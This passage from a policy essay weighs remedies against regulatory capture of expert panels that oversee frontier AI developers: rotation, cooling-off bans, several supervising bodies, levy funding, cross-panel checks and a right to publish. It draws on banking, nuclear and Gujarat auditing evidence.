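Wills suggests moving supervisors to another institution at least every five years. The idea is plausible, but solid evidence that rotation prevents capture is hard to find. Rotation also has a clear drawback, because members must learn how a new company works each time they move. If that takes a year, it uses up a third of a three-year posting but only a sixth of a six-year one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has twice extended its limit on resident inspectors' postings, most recently because the posts were hard to fill.

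Rotation also means that a member who moves from one AI developer to another takes the first company's secrets to a competitor, a problem nuclear inspectors rarely face. Members could return to their home institutions for a year between postings, and many of the secrets would be out of date by the end of that year. Replacing a third of the panel at a time would preserve some knowledge of the company, though newcomers might pick up the remaining members' habits.

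#### Cooling-off periods

For one year after senior bank examiners leave their jobs, federal law bars them from working for a bank they recently supervised. *Closing the Revolving Door*, a study of federal employees in general by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, found that many had salaries just below the level at which restrictions on later jobs begin, apparently because they accepted less pay to keep their options open. This suggests that the prospect of a private job influences officials and that they will look for ways around a ban.

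A ban on former members joining AI companies would need to cover every frontier developer, because otherwise they could join the host company's competitors. If a member earns $250,000 at a public body and could earn $1 million at a developer, a two-year ban would cost them up to $1.5 million, so some of the best candidates would refuse the post. The public body could keep former members on its staff during the ban, but it could not match a developer's pay. One year might be a reasonable compromise, with a longer ban on lobbying former colleagues.

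#### Members from several public bodies

The comparison of state and federal bank supervisors gives this remedy better support than most. Having a second agency examine the same banks led to more downgrades and showed that the first was more lenient. The drawback was that banks received inconsistent ratings, depending on which agency's turn it was to examine them.

The company must not be able to choose among the bodies. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status so that a different federal agency, with a reputation for leniency, would supervise it. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year. A developer that could swap a critical university for a friendly agency could avoid scrutiny in the same way. Including a body from another country, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest for their regulator, would make political control harder still, but agreeing on who may see classified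 information would be difficult.

#### Funding by levy

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually good evidence on how to pay outside checkers. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under this system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

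The new system changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the common fund. Repeating a pollution measurement is also much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a company treats safety seriously. Still, this is the most direct evidence for any of the seven remedies, and it supports paying for panels through a levy.

A levy does not remove the danger if one company contributes much of the money. Before the 2008 crisis, the agency that supervised Washington Mutual received 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue from that one bank, which became the largest bank failure in American history. Five developers paying equal shares would each contribute 20 per cent. The law should therefore fix the amount for several years, so that a developer can't threaten to leave or pay late. Nguyen and colleagues would put multiyear funding and access to models in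 a single agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

#### Comparison across companies

Once a year, members of another panel could judge a safety decision that the first panel has also judged, without seeing its advice, to check whether the first panel has become lenient. If they were much more worried, the public bodies would need to find out why. The Gujarat experiment and the study of bank ratings both relied on a second look like this, though neither tested it separately.

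The visitors would see a competitor's secrets, so this works best for a few past decisions whose commercial details are no longer sensitive. Comparisons can also mislead when all the panels share an outlook. Wills suggests appointing a devil's advocate, and a panel could give that role to an outsider with no career in AI.

#### A right to publish

Bank supervisors work largely in secret, and the public heard the discussions at Goldman only because Segarra carried a hidden recorder. A right to publish gives panel members a lawful way to object and makes it riskier to press them to soften a finding. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic show that a developer can tolerate outsiders publishing their objections, though Anthropic's redactions show how much a company may still withhold.

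The members themselves must have the right to publish, not only the agency that employs them, because an agency can stop publishing, as CAISSI did. For example, three members could be allowed to release a short statement after an independent person, such as a retired judge, briefly checks it for trade secrets and classified details. Members should save this right for serious cases. If they used it often, employees might become cautious with them, as the New York Fed's staff feared Goldman would with the Fed.
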